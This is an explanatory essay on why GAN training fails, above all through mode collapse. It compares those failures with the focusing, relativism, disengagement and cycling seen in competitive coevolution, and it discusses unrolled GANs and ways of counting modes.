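# Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks as a gradient-based form of coevolutionary gaming

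## How GANs and competitive coevolution work

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from a collection of real data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real from generated samples more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its samples as more likely to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police.

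By then, researchers in evolutionary computation, who search for solutions by imitating natural selection, had worked for more than two decades on a similar arrangement called competitive coevolution. Two opposed populations evolve side by side, and an individual's score depends on its results against the other population. Competitive coevolution fails in several known ways, and GAN training also fails, most famously through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the data. How closely these failures resemble each other depends on how each method uses scores.

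### One training step of a GAN

Take a training set of handwritten digits, one of the datasets that Goodfellow and colleagues used. A training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random vectors, written $z$, and run them through the generator. The result is a batch of fake digits, $G(z)$.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real digits, $x$.
3. Run both batches through the discriminator, which gives every digit a score $D$ between 0 and 1.
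4. Update the discriminator. Its objective is the batch average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The first term grows as real digits score closer to 1, the second as fakes score closer to 0. Compute the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change of the discriminator's weights raises this average fastest, and move the weights a little that way.
5. Draw a fresh batch of random vectors, generate and score again, and update the generator while leaving the discriminator alone. The generator's loss is the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, which falls as the fakes score higher.

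The gradient in the last step passes through the discriminator. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, first computes how the score would change if each pixel of the fake digit changed, and then how each pixel would change if each generator weight changed. The generator therefore never receives a real digit. Its only information about the data is the slope of the discriminator's score at the fakes it has just made. Goodfellow and colleagues listed this as a possible advantage, since pieces of the training images cannot pass straight into the generator's weights. However, any defect in the discriminator also affects the only training signal the generator receives.

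The 2014 GAN algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but the experiments used one, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit.

The other choice concerns the generator's loss. Early in training the fakes are poor, the discriminator scores them near zero, and $\log(1 - D)$ provides little gradient. The generator was therefore trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Suppose the discriminator ends in a sigmoid, which turns an unbounded number into a probability, and a fake scores 0.01. With respect to that unbounded number, the original loss has a slope of size 0.01 and the substitute a slope of size 0.99. According to the 2014 analysis, both losses have the same fixed point.

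### The objective and its ideal solution

Written as one formula, the original game is

$$\min_G \max_D \; V, \qquad V = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{real } x} \, \log D(x) \; + \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{random } z} \, \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

where the first mean runs over the real data and the second over the random inputs. Discriminator updates push $V$ up and generator updates push it down. It is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

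Goodfellow and colleagues solved this game under ideal conditions. Freeze the generator and look at a single possible sample $x$. Real data produce it with density $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and the generator with density $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$, so it contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the objective. Ordinary calculus gives the value of $D(x)$ that makes this largest:

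$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

In an equal mix of real and generated samples, the optimal score for $x$ is the fraction of its occurrences that are real.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, which depends only on the generator. To calculate this divergence, the two distributions are averaged, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of two probabilities) is measured from each one to that average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two results. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator reaches the minimum of $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$, only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for everything.

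Suppose the data are digits, half 1s and half 7s, and the generator produces only perfect 1s. The best discriminator gives a 1 the score 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and gives a 7 the score 1. The objective is then about $-0.95$, well above the minimum, and the divergence is about 0.22. The ideal game therefore penalises an omission even when every sample is flawless, and a generator that minimises the objective covers all of the data.

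The proof needs conditions that no real training run meets. It assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that the updates act directly on the generator's probability distribution, where the problem is convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point). In practice, updates act on a network's weights. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the results depend on convexity and do not apply to networks trained this way. The 2014 paper had already warned that if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it can map many different random inputs to the same output. The paper called this "the Helvetica scenario", an early name for mode collapse.

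### One generation of competitive coevolution

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the classic experiment in coevolution, a search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, such as "compare items 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order", that must put any input into order. For 16 items, people had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 63, then 62, and then 60 in 1969.

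Hillis first ran ordinary simulated evolution. He placed 65,536 candidate networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, and started them all with the 32 opening comparisons that most good known networks share. He scored each network by the fraction of test inputs it sorted correctly. The better half bred with near neighbours on the grid, and their offspring received random mutations. The best network this produced needed 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

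He saw two causes. The population had settled on a decent solution that it could not improve without first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, almost every viable network passed most of them, so the scores hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones.

He responded by letting the tests evolve too. A second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, shared the grid with the networks. Each generation has these stages.

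- Evaluation: each network sorts the inputs of the parasite at its own grid location. The network scores by what it sorts correctly and the parasite by the number of inputs on which the network fails.
- Selection: the worse-scoring half of each population leaves no offspring.
- Variation: the survivors recombine with neighbours, and mutation changes about one site in a thousand.

When many networks share a flaw, the parasites, which are test sets, multiply if they expose it, and networks with the flaw become less common. Hillis described waves of epidemic and immunity that kept the population of networks changing. The best network used 61 comparisons, one more than the record for the fewest.

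The evidence for this famous result is weaker than its fame suggests. Hillis reports that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best network from each procedure and doesn't report the number of runs or any averages. Some populations with parasites ran for tens of thousands of generations, while those without ran for up to 5,000, though he says the populations without parasites had usually stalled within a few hundred. The encoding also ruled out any network with fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search could at best have tied the record.

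His diagnosis of the easy tests has held up better. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point in the GAN paper about noise-contrastive estimation, an older method that trains a model to tell real data from a *fixed* source of noise. They write that learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a small subset of the variables. In both cases, a fixed opponent stops being informative once the learner is moderately good, and the proposed remedy is an opponent that keeps changing.

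Hillis-style coevolution and GANs use the score differently. Hillis-style coevolution makes random changes and selects among the results, so it needs only a number from each contest. A GAN usually has one network on each side and no selection. It uses the gradient of the score to change every weight, and it keeps the change whether or not the network improves.

In *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) showed that GAN training and competitive coevolution can be combined in a single loop. They kept populations of generators and discriminators, scored every pairing with the GAN objective, ranked the networks and selected among them, then updated them with gradient steps instead of random mutations. An updated network replaced its parent only if it scored better. Seen this way, ordinary GAN training is coevolution with one generator and one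 discriminator, where the gradient guides each mutation and nothing checks whether the mutation helped.

### Turing Learning, a case between the two

Li, Gauci and Groß used an evolutionary version of the GAN's contest before GANs were introduced. Their July 2013 paper, *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction*, presented a method for inferring the rules behind an animal's behaviour. The method evolved a population of models of the animal alongside a population of classifiers. The classifiers were small neural networks, each with 26 adjustable parameters, that classified a record of movement as coming from either the animal or a model. A model's fitness was the number of classifiers, out of 100, that classified it as the animal. A classifier's fitness was its number of correct classifications in 200 trials, half on models and half on the animal.

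This is the GAN arrangement with yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities and an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The GAN preprint followed eleven months later, in June 2014. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) later introduced the name Turing Learning and described GANs as "independently invented" but "essentially based on the same idea". Li, Gauci and Groß have an interest in saying so, but the fitness rules support their claim, and the GAN paper cites neither their work nor Hillis's.

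The 2013 "animal" was a simulation that moved along a line at a speed determined by the light around it and four hidden parameters. Two of the parameters had a visible effect only after the light had switched repeatedly between bright and dark. When the classifiers controlled the light, the models recovered all four parameters reasonably well over 100 runs. When the light varied at random, this switching pattern almost never occurred, so the classifiers could not tell the animal from a model with the wrong values for those two parameters. The models were therefore under no selection pressure to correct the two values, which stayed wrong.

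The 2016 experiments moved to swarms of robots and revealed a different weakness. For a swarm that gathers into a cluster, the models came close to the true rules, with mean errors between 0.01 and 0.07 on settings that range from −1 to 1. But when the classifiers were tested on a grid of 14,641 possible models, the one with the highest fitness in its generation fluctuated between 62% and 80% accuracy, while the most accurate one in the population rose above 95%. Fitness was computed only against current opponents. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the models soon becoming nearly alike, so that selection favoured classifiers that were expert on that narrow group and poor on everything else.

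Turing Learning is a less complete precedent in one respect, because each model in the robot experiments had only a single rule of behaviour to recover. The question of which parts of a distribution a model leaves out therefore hardly arises there, whereas a GAN's generator must reproduce a distribution of varied samples in the right proportions.

### Where GANs stand in 2026

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, have replaced GANs as the dominant approach to high-fidelity synthesis, according to the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Among the reasons it gives are that diffusion models train by stable regression, with no opponent, and that they cover the modes of the data broadly. But they generate images more slowly. The original diffusion recipe used 1,000 steps for one image,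 whereas a GAN needs a single pass.

Adversarial losses are still used because slow image generators can be sped up through distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to do in one or a few steps what a slow "teacher" does in many. In adversarial distillation, a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's. According to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), a common discriminator design freezes a copy of a diffusion model and trains only small scoring heads on top of it. The paper's own system, like many others, combines the adversarial loss with a second objective.

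Purely adversarial distillation is rarer, and Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, blame its past trouble on the design of the discriminator. Their one-step student of SDXL, a large text-to-image model, beat its multi-step teacher on FID, a standard measure of the distance between the statistics of real and generated images. Their discriminator passes images through a frozen vision network and then applies a random mixing to the resulting features. Traditionally, this mixing is drawn once and kept. When the mixing was fixed, image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined, while the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin. They concluded that the two networks had adapted to each other around one particular mixing of the features.

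One of their tests for this is weak. Swapping in a fresh mixing cut the margin from about 5 to about 0, but any trained network would do worse with scrambled inputs. In a stronger test, they trained simple classifiers from scratch and found that real and generated images were harder to tell apart through the old mixing than through a fresh one, as one would expect if the generator had removed mainly the differences visible in the view it trained against. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline.

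## Which GAN failures were matched to which evolutionary ones

The claim that GANs fail in the same ways as competitive coevolution comes from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who trained populations of generators against populations of discriminators. They write that researchers in evolutionary computation had identified most of the pathologies of GAN training decades earlier. In a single sentence, they match focusing with mode collapse, relativism with discriminator collapse, and loss of gradient with vanishing gradients. They cite earlier studies of the evolutionary failures but move on to a remedy without arguing that the paired failures share a cause.

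Two later papers from the same MIT laboratory repeat the idea in weaker form. In *Lipizzaner*, Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018) refer to a "similarity" between the two sets of behaviours. In *Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System*, Toutouh and O'Reilly (2021) name only focusing and loss of gradient, and omit relativism without explaining why.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also list oscillation among the failures of GAN training, but they don't match it to an evolutionary failure. The obvious match is cycling, which Bader-Natal and Pollack (2004), in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, treat as a separate failure from relativism and disengagement (another name for loss of gradient). The last row below adds this match to the 2018 correspondence.

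| Failure in coevolution | Failure in GAN training | Who pairs them |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing: a population specialises on its present opponents' weaknesses and loses general ability | Mode collapse: the generator produces only a few of the data's modes (distinct clusters, such as one digit), or minor variants of a few outputs | Al-Dujaili and colleagues |
| Relativism: scores against the opponent do not track objective ability, so ability can stall or fall unseen | Discriminator collapse: the discriminator gets stuck in a poor state that its own gradient does not lead out of | Al-Dujaili and colleagues |
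| Loss of gradient, or disengagement: one side wins or loses every contest, so fitness no longer separates its members | Vanishing gradients: the generator's loss has almost no slope, so its weights hardly move | Al-Dujaili and colleagues |
| Cycling: strategies return in turn, each beating the last, without lasting improvement | Oscillation: the two networks keep changing in response to each other and never settle | An addition, not part of the 2018 correspondence |

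### The numbers game

The evolutionary side is easiest to understand in a model that *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced for this purpose. In its simplest version, each individual is a number from 0 to 100, which *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes as the count of 1s in a 100-bit string. Two populations evolve against each other. Each individual meets a random sample of opponents from the other population, and the larger number wins each contest. An individual's fitness is the share of these opponents that it beats.

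The algorithm never uses the number itself as a score, but an observer can read it and compare how well an individual does against its opponents with its objective ability. Such a trivial task is useful because in most applications nobody has a measure of objective ability.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that scored individuals by their number would have no difficulty here. In *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Noble reports that coevolution can also succeed, with two populations of 25 both climbing to the maximum when each individual meets 15 opponents. The failures appear after small changes to this setup.

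**Loss of gradient** occurs when the populations disengage, which happens periodically if each individual faces one opponent instead of 15. Suppose one population holds numbers between 60 and 65 and the other holds numbers between 50 and 55. Everyone in the first population wins every contest and everyone in the second loses, so a 65 has no more offspring than a 60. Selection stops on both sides, and random mutation takes over. A larger sample of opponents presumably helps because it makes good individuals distinguishable from lucky ones before the populations drift that far apart.

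Disengagement can last for many generations, as Cartlidge's variant shows. He gave each individual five opponents and biased mutation in one population, the "parasites", so that a mutated bit became a 1 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the other population, the "hosts". In a typical run the populations were disengaged from about generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500. They got worse during these periods because mutation alone determined the strings, so the parasites drifted towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50.

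With a tilt of 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged. The size of the gap probably explains the difference. Chance typically shifts the number of ones in a random string of this length by five or fewer, so a gap of 25 occasionally closes, but a gap of 40 almost never does. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) later proposed another countermeasure to disengagement in *Substitution of the Fittest*, and again tested it in a minimal domain.

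Modeling **focusing** requires individuals with more than one ability, so each individual now has ten numbers. The best possible individual has a 10 in every position. The position where two opponents differ most decides their contest.

A specialist with a 10 in the first position and a 3 in the other nine beats an all-rounder with a 6 everywhere, although the specialist's numbers add up to 37 and the all-rounder's to 60. They differ by 4 in the first position and by 3 in the rest, and only the position with the largest difference counts. Noble reports that the populations specialised in a few positions at a time and that no true generalists evolved. An individual with ten 10s would never lose, but selection does not lead there, because neglecting an ability does no harm until some opponent's lead in it is the largest difference between the two.

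Cartlidge calls this overspecialisation and gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so the players hit harder and harder while the rest of their game decays. An all-round player would then beat them.

**Relativism and cycling.** Now let the position in which two opponents are most *similar* settle the contest. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, write this rule out for pairs of numbers and give three pairs that beat each other in a circle:

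- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because the second numbers are closer together and 2 is more than 1.
- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because the first numbers are closer together and 0 is more than −1.
- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because the second numbers are closer together and 1 is more than 0.

If we start with (2, 1) and each winner replaces the loser, the sum of the pair falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0, even though each new pair beats the one before it. The next winner is (2, 1) again. This return to the start is cycling, and the fall in ability despite repeated wins is relativism. Noble reports that objective ability also fell in the ten-number version, because of selection rather than random drift.

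The two failures are hard to separate in this model because one rule produces both. Watson and Pollack say a cycling population "chases its own tail". They add that oscillation does not require strategies that beat each other in a circle. Either a gap between perceived and external performance or strategies with several dimensions can cause it alone.

A search can still make progress when superiority runs in a circle. Funes and Pujals analysed about the simplest possible search, in which a single pair of numbers mutates at random and the mutant replaces its parent if it beats it. They proved that in the game above, the pair climbs at a constant speed on average. Half of the winning mutations raise both numbers. The other half raise one number a little and lower the other by more, as in the step from (−1, 2) to (0, 0), but they do not cancel the progress.

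The search does worse in other games. If the winning mutations balance exactly, it wanders without direction. In what Funes and Pujals call a deceiving game, it moves steadily towards pairs that lose to their own ancestors. Whether a search fails therefore depends on the direction in which the winning mutations take it, and knowing that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A does little to predict failure.

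Bucci and Pollack, in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution*, showed that a large class of coevolutionary problems amounts to comparing lists of numbers, as in the example of tennis players described by ten numbers. The lessons from that example therefore apply well beyond it. But the paper was written before GANs existed, and its concepts have to be translated before they can be applied to them.

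### Translating the terms

Most of the mapping between GAN training and coevolution comes from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who treat a gradient step as a mutation and the GAN objective as fitness, with a minus sign for generators. Under this mapping, each population in ordinary GAN training is a single network.

Populations are awkward to match because an individual in the numbers game has one fixed set of abilities, whereas a generator produces a whole distribution of samples. Diversity among networks is therefore separate from diversity among the samples each one produces. Ten generators that each draw a different digit form a diverse population, yet every one of them has collapsed. If the ten were instead near-copies of a generator that draws all the digits, the population would be uniform but there would be no mode collapse. Toutouh and O'Reilly mention that researchers attribute focusing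 and loss of gradient to a lack of diversity. They mean diversity among the individuals in a population, whereas mode collapse is a lack of diversity among a generator's samples.

One could instead treat each sample as an individual and the generator as the population. Mode collapse would then look like a population whose members have all become alike, another familiar evolutionary problem. But mutation no longer translates well, because it can change one member of a population without changing the others, whereas a generator's samples all depend on the same weights. A gradient step that improves its 1s can make its 7s worse.

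### How well the pairs fit

Of the paired failures, loss of gradient in coevolution and vanishing gradients in GANs have the most similar definitions. In both, the contest has become so one-sided that the loser can no longer learn from the outcome how to improve. However, "gradient" means a difference in fitness between individuals in coevolution, but the slope of one network's loss in a GAN.

Suppose that two generators' fakes score 0.001 and 0.002. An evolutionary algorithm that ranks them would pick the second without any trouble. With the original GAN loss, both generators would barely move. The GAN failure is also easier to repair in this case, since switching to the $\log D$ loss restores the slope. Cartlidge tried something comparable on his disengaged populations, changing the formula that turned a parasite's wins into fitness, and it had no effect. If every parasite wins every contest,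 any formula gives them all the same fitness. (Changing the loss does not help a GAN either if the discriminator's output is flat around the fakes even before the final sigmoid.)

Cycling in coevolution and oscillation in GANs also match as descriptions, at least where the networks return to earlier states, but their mechanisms may differ. The numbers game cycles because selection accepts whatever beats the current individual. Gradient steps do not choose between finished strategies, and they could cycle for reasons unrelated to strategies beating each other in a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors.

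The match between focusing and mode collapse is looser. Focusing is defined partly by its cause, specialisation on the present opponent's weaknesses, while mode collapse is defined only by its result. The two coincide if a generator drops the 7s because 1s are better at fooling the current discriminator. But a network with too little capacity to draw every digit might also drop the 7s, and that would be mode collapse without focusing. Al-Dujaili and colleagues themselves mention that mode collapse may arise from an asymmetry in the minimax problem. Calling mode collapse a case of focusing is therefore a hypothesis about its cause that needs evidence from training runs.

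Mode collapse is in one respect a clearer concept than overspecialisation. Cartlidge calls overspecialisation subjective, because a specialised population is *over*specialised only if somebody wanted all-round ability. A GAN's training data define the range of outputs wanted, so a loss of variety can be measured, for example when half of the training digits are 7s and the generator draws none.

Relativism and discriminator collapse are the weakest match. Discriminator collapse is a bad state of one network, while relativism is a mismatch between score and ability that can affect either side. Relativism comes from scoring each competitor against an opponent. Cartlidge traces all of coevolution's characteristic failures to that practice, so relativism looks more like a condition of the whole method than one failure among several.

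A collapsed discriminator would cause relativism, since a generator could score well against it with poor samples, but relativism can also arise when the evaluator works correctly. In the numbers game, every contest follows the rules, yet ability still falls. The robot-swarm classifiers of Li, Gauci and Groß, whose fitness was a poor measure of their accuracy, are another example.

Relativism is a better match for a different GAN problem, which is that loss curves give little information about progress. When the generator's loss falls, its fakes may have improved or the discriminator may have got worse. Cartlidge makes the same point about plots of fitness over time in coevolution. Fitness in generation 0 and fitness in a later generation are different variables because the opponents have changed, so the curve can rise while both populations get worse. On this reading, relativism belongs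 in the table beside the loss-curve problem, and Toutouh and O'Reilly lost little by leaving the original pair out.

### Four differences that could break the analogy

Matching descriptions are weak evidence while the machinery differs in ways that could matter. There are at least four.

1. A GAN has one network on each side, and coevolution has a population. Going from 15 opponents to one was enough to disrupt the numbers game, and ordinary GAN training sits at one. If this difference matters, adding generators and discriminators should prevent failures, which is what the Lipizzaner experiments tried. The theory offers less encouragement. Funes and Pujals found that larger populations do not rescue a search whose winning mutations balance out, though their individuals competed with their own mutants and not with a second population.

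2. The generator receives the discriminator's gradient, and evolution receives only scores. A population has to stumble on an opponent's weakness by random mutation before selection can spread it. Backpropagation gives the generator a direction for every pixel at once. One would expect GANs to exploit a weakness faster, and perhaps to reach weaknesses that random changes would practically never hit. The same dependence lets learning stall when the scores still differ but the slope has gone.

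3. Real data anchor the discriminator. In the numbers game only comparisons count, so both populations can decline together and nothing in their scores will reveal it. Half of a discriminator's training batch is real, and if it starts to take real 7s for fakes, its own objective drops immediately. This should limit how far the two networks can drift into a private contest. GANs are not alone in having such an anchor, though. Hillis's sorting networks either sorted an input or did not, whatever the parasites were doing, and the classifiers in Turing Learning judged records of the original behaviour as well as records of the models. The contrast is with the numbers game more than with coevolution in general.

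4. The generator never sees the data. Hillis's sorting networks met their anchor directly, since each one had to put actual inputs in order. The generator's anchor is second-hand: a discriminator can score real 7s correctly and still give a generator that draws only 1s no slope in the direction of a 7.

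## How a generator collapses onto a few outputs

If mode collapse is a form of focusing, a generator should drop modes because a few outputs do better than the rest against the current discriminator. The GAN objective rewards dropping modes in this way, even in a game with only two modes.

### The best response to a fixed discriminator

When the discriminator is held fixed, every possible output has a fixed score. The generator's loss is then an average over its outputs, weighted by how often it produces each one, and an average is never better than its best member. The generator's best response (the strategy that scores highest against the current opponent) is therefore to turn every random input into the one output with the highest score. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them does equally well. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*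 (2018) gives a formal proof. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, conclude that every generator update in ordinary GAN training is a partial collapse towards a single point.

Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator produces A 90% of the time. The optimal score for each mode is again the fraction of its occurrences that are real.

1. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83.
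2. The generator's best response is to produce only B.
3. The retrained discriminator gives B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, and A a score of 1.
4. The best response is now to produce only A, after which the scores swap and the generator jumps back to B.

Here the discriminator's scores always show correctly which mode the generator produces too rarely, but the generator's best response overshoots the correct proportion every time.

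A gradient step moves the generator only part of the way to its best response. Starting from 90% A, a small step moves a little probability from A to B, which is an improvement. If the discriminator returned to its optimum after every such step, this generator would settle at half and half. It overshoots only if it moves a long way before the discriminator adjusts. This is a real risk in practice, because the discriminator often gets just one small update for each generator update.

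### Min-max and max-min

The table below gives the GAN objective, which the generator is trained to lower, for three generators. In the middle column, the discriminator is fixed at its optimum against a generator that outputs 90% A. In the last column, the discriminator adapts fully to each generator.

| Generator's share of A | Objective with the old discriminator | Objective with a fully adapted discriminator |
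|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| 50% | −1.72 | −1.39 |
| 0% | −2.40 | −0.95 |

Producing only B is the best of the three choices against the old discriminator and the worst once the discriminator has adapted.

In the min-max problem, the generator commits first and the discriminator adapts to it, so the last column applies and the balanced generator wins. In the max-min problem, the discriminator commits first. The generator then knows the scores and puts everything on the higher one. The discriminator's safest choice is to score both modes at ½, and every generator then gets −1.39, whether it is balanced or produces only one mode. Both orders lead to the same value in this small game, but only min-max singles out the balanced generator. (With neural networks, where the objective is no longer convex, the values can differ too.)

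The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests the difference between min-max and max-min as a possible cause of mode collapse. When the training algorithm computes the generator's gradient, it treats the discriminator's weights as constants, so the gradient leaves out the discriminator's reaction, which is the "max" in min-max. Alternating gradient steps favour neither order. According to the tutorial, people use them hoping for min-max and often get something like max-min.

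The tutorial also argues against a popular alternative explanation, which blames the Jensen-Shannon divergence. GANs built to minimise another divergence that heavily penalises missing modes also collapse. Generators often keep fewer modes than the Jensen-Shannon divergence would favour. Complete collapse to one output is rare. More often, a generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

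Training the discriminator longer before each generator update brings it closer to the optimum that the convergence proof assumes, but this remedy has worked poorly in practice. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) describes restarting a large image GAN from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a known collapse. Extra discriminator steps either had no effect or delayed the collapse but severely impaired training. Slowing the generator down let training run for over 100,000 more iterations in some cases, but image quality then stalled or slowly declined. This is only indirect evidence about lost modes, because the collapse was a breakdown of the run in which certain measures of the generator's weights exploded.

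### Unrolling the discriminator

Metz and colleagues tried to put the missing reaction back into the generator's gradient. One generator update in their method, called unrolling, works like this:

1. Copy the current discriminator.
2. Train the copy for K steps against the current generator, keeping a record of every calculation.
3. Evaluate the GAN objective with the trained copy in place of the real discriminator.
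4. Compute the gradient of the result with respect to the generator's weights, going back through the generated samples and also through the K training steps.
5. Update the generator, throw the copy away, and give the real discriminator one ordinary update.

Write $\theta_G$ for the generator's weights, $\theta_D^K$ for the copy's weights after K steps, and $f$ for the objective. The gradient is

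$$\frac{\mathrm{d}f}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\theta_D^K}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G}$$

The term $\partial f/\partial\theta_G$ is the ordinary slope with the discriminator held fixed. The product after it measures how a change in the generator would alter the objective through its effect on the copy's training. In the two-mode game, this product makes the generator's gradient account for how B's score will fall as the generator moves towards B.

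Extra discriminator steps give the generator a better-trained opponent, but the generator's gradient still lacks this product because it is computed with that opponent held fixed. Metz and colleagues found that the full gradient did better than extra steps on a toy problem. The product disappears at both extremes of K. With K = 0, the method is ordinary GAN training. With a very large K, the copy reaches an optimum, where small changes to its weights no longer affect the objective, so the generator follows the gradient of the true min-max loss.

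The toy problem was a ring of eight small Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters of points in the plane. Without unrolling, the generator moved around the ring from cluster to cluster and never put much probability on more than one at a time. With ten unrolling steps, it quickly spread over all eight. Metz and colleagues saw the same contrast with handwritten digits when they used an awkward generator that drew each image column by column. Without unrolling, it cycled through digit-like blobs, while with 20 unrolling steps it appeared to cover the whole dataset.

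The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to K. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* estimates that fully optimising the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, so it is somewhat surprising that ten help at all.

### Counting the modes

On the ring, missing clusters are easy to see. Visual inspection doesn't reveal which modes are missing from images, because a person looks at a few dozen samples and the data may have many more modes than that. Dropping modes can even make the samples look better, since the generator can use its capacity for the most typical images.

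To count the modes a generator covers, Metz and colleagues adapted an idea from *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). They put three random handwritten digits into the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, used a separate digit classifier to read the three channels, and counted how many combinations appeared at least once. They also computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the generator's distribution over the combinations and a uniform one, which is zero if all 1,000 appear equally often.

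The last column below converts the divergence into the number of equally common modes that would give the same value, assuming natural logarithms. With a uniform target, this number is 1,000 divided by the exponential of the divergence.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | Unrolling steps | Modes seen at least once | Divergence | Equivalent number of equally common modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
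| One quarter | 0 | 31 | 5.99 | 2.5 |
| One quarter | 10 | 327 | 4.66 | 9 |
| One half | 0 | 628 | 2.58 | 76 |
| One half | 10 | 817 | 1.43 | 239 |

Unrolling improved both measures, but they indicate very different amounts of diversity. A mode counts as covered if it appears once in 25,600 samples, whereas a generator that used all modes equally would produce each about 26 times. The generator that covered 327 modes was about as diverse as one that produces nine modes equally often. A count of modes should therefore always come with a measure of their proportions. The count also depends on the classifier, which has to assign every sample, even an illegible one, to some combination.

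In these 2016 experiments, Metz and colleagues used networks small enough to miss some modes, because reasonably sized networks had covered all 1,000 without unrolling. With the half-size discriminator, the generator covered fewer modes with one unrolling step than with none (524 against 628), but the runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Nobody has a list of the modes in a set of photographs, so Metz and colleagues used two other tests for them. The first searches for the random input that makes the generator reproduce a given training image most closely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the generators trained with ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and those trained without unrolling for less than 1%, although samples from the two looked equally good. This test measures what a generator can produce but not how often it does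 so. The second compares the distances between random pairs of samples with the distances between pairs of real images, since collapsed samples lie too close together. They say that none of their measures is conclusive alone.

### Collapse against a perfect discriminator

The collapse described so far happens when the generator moves too far before the discriminator reacts. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) showed that a generator can also get stuck when the discriminator is always optimal.

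The original convergence argument lets the generator shift probability directly from one point to another. A real generator produces samples, which have to pass through the space between the two points. Suppose there are two data points, A and B, and two generated points, both at A. As one generated point moves toward B, with the discriminator always adapting perfectly, the objective (which Sun and colleagues scale to half the size used above) changes as follows.

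| Position of the generated points | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one on its way to B | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one on B | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the standard loss, the generator's loss rises as soon as the generated point leaves A, because the discriminator can no longer confuse it with the real point there and easily identifies it as fake. The loss drops below its starting value only when the point reaches B. Collapse is therefore a local minimum, since every small move away from it raises the loss.

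Sun and colleagues proved that the standard loss has $n^n - n!$ of these bad minima when there are $n$ distinct data points. There are $n^n$ ways to place $n$ generated points on the data points, and only $n!$ of them use every data point once. Three data points give 21 bad minima, and ten give almost ten billion.

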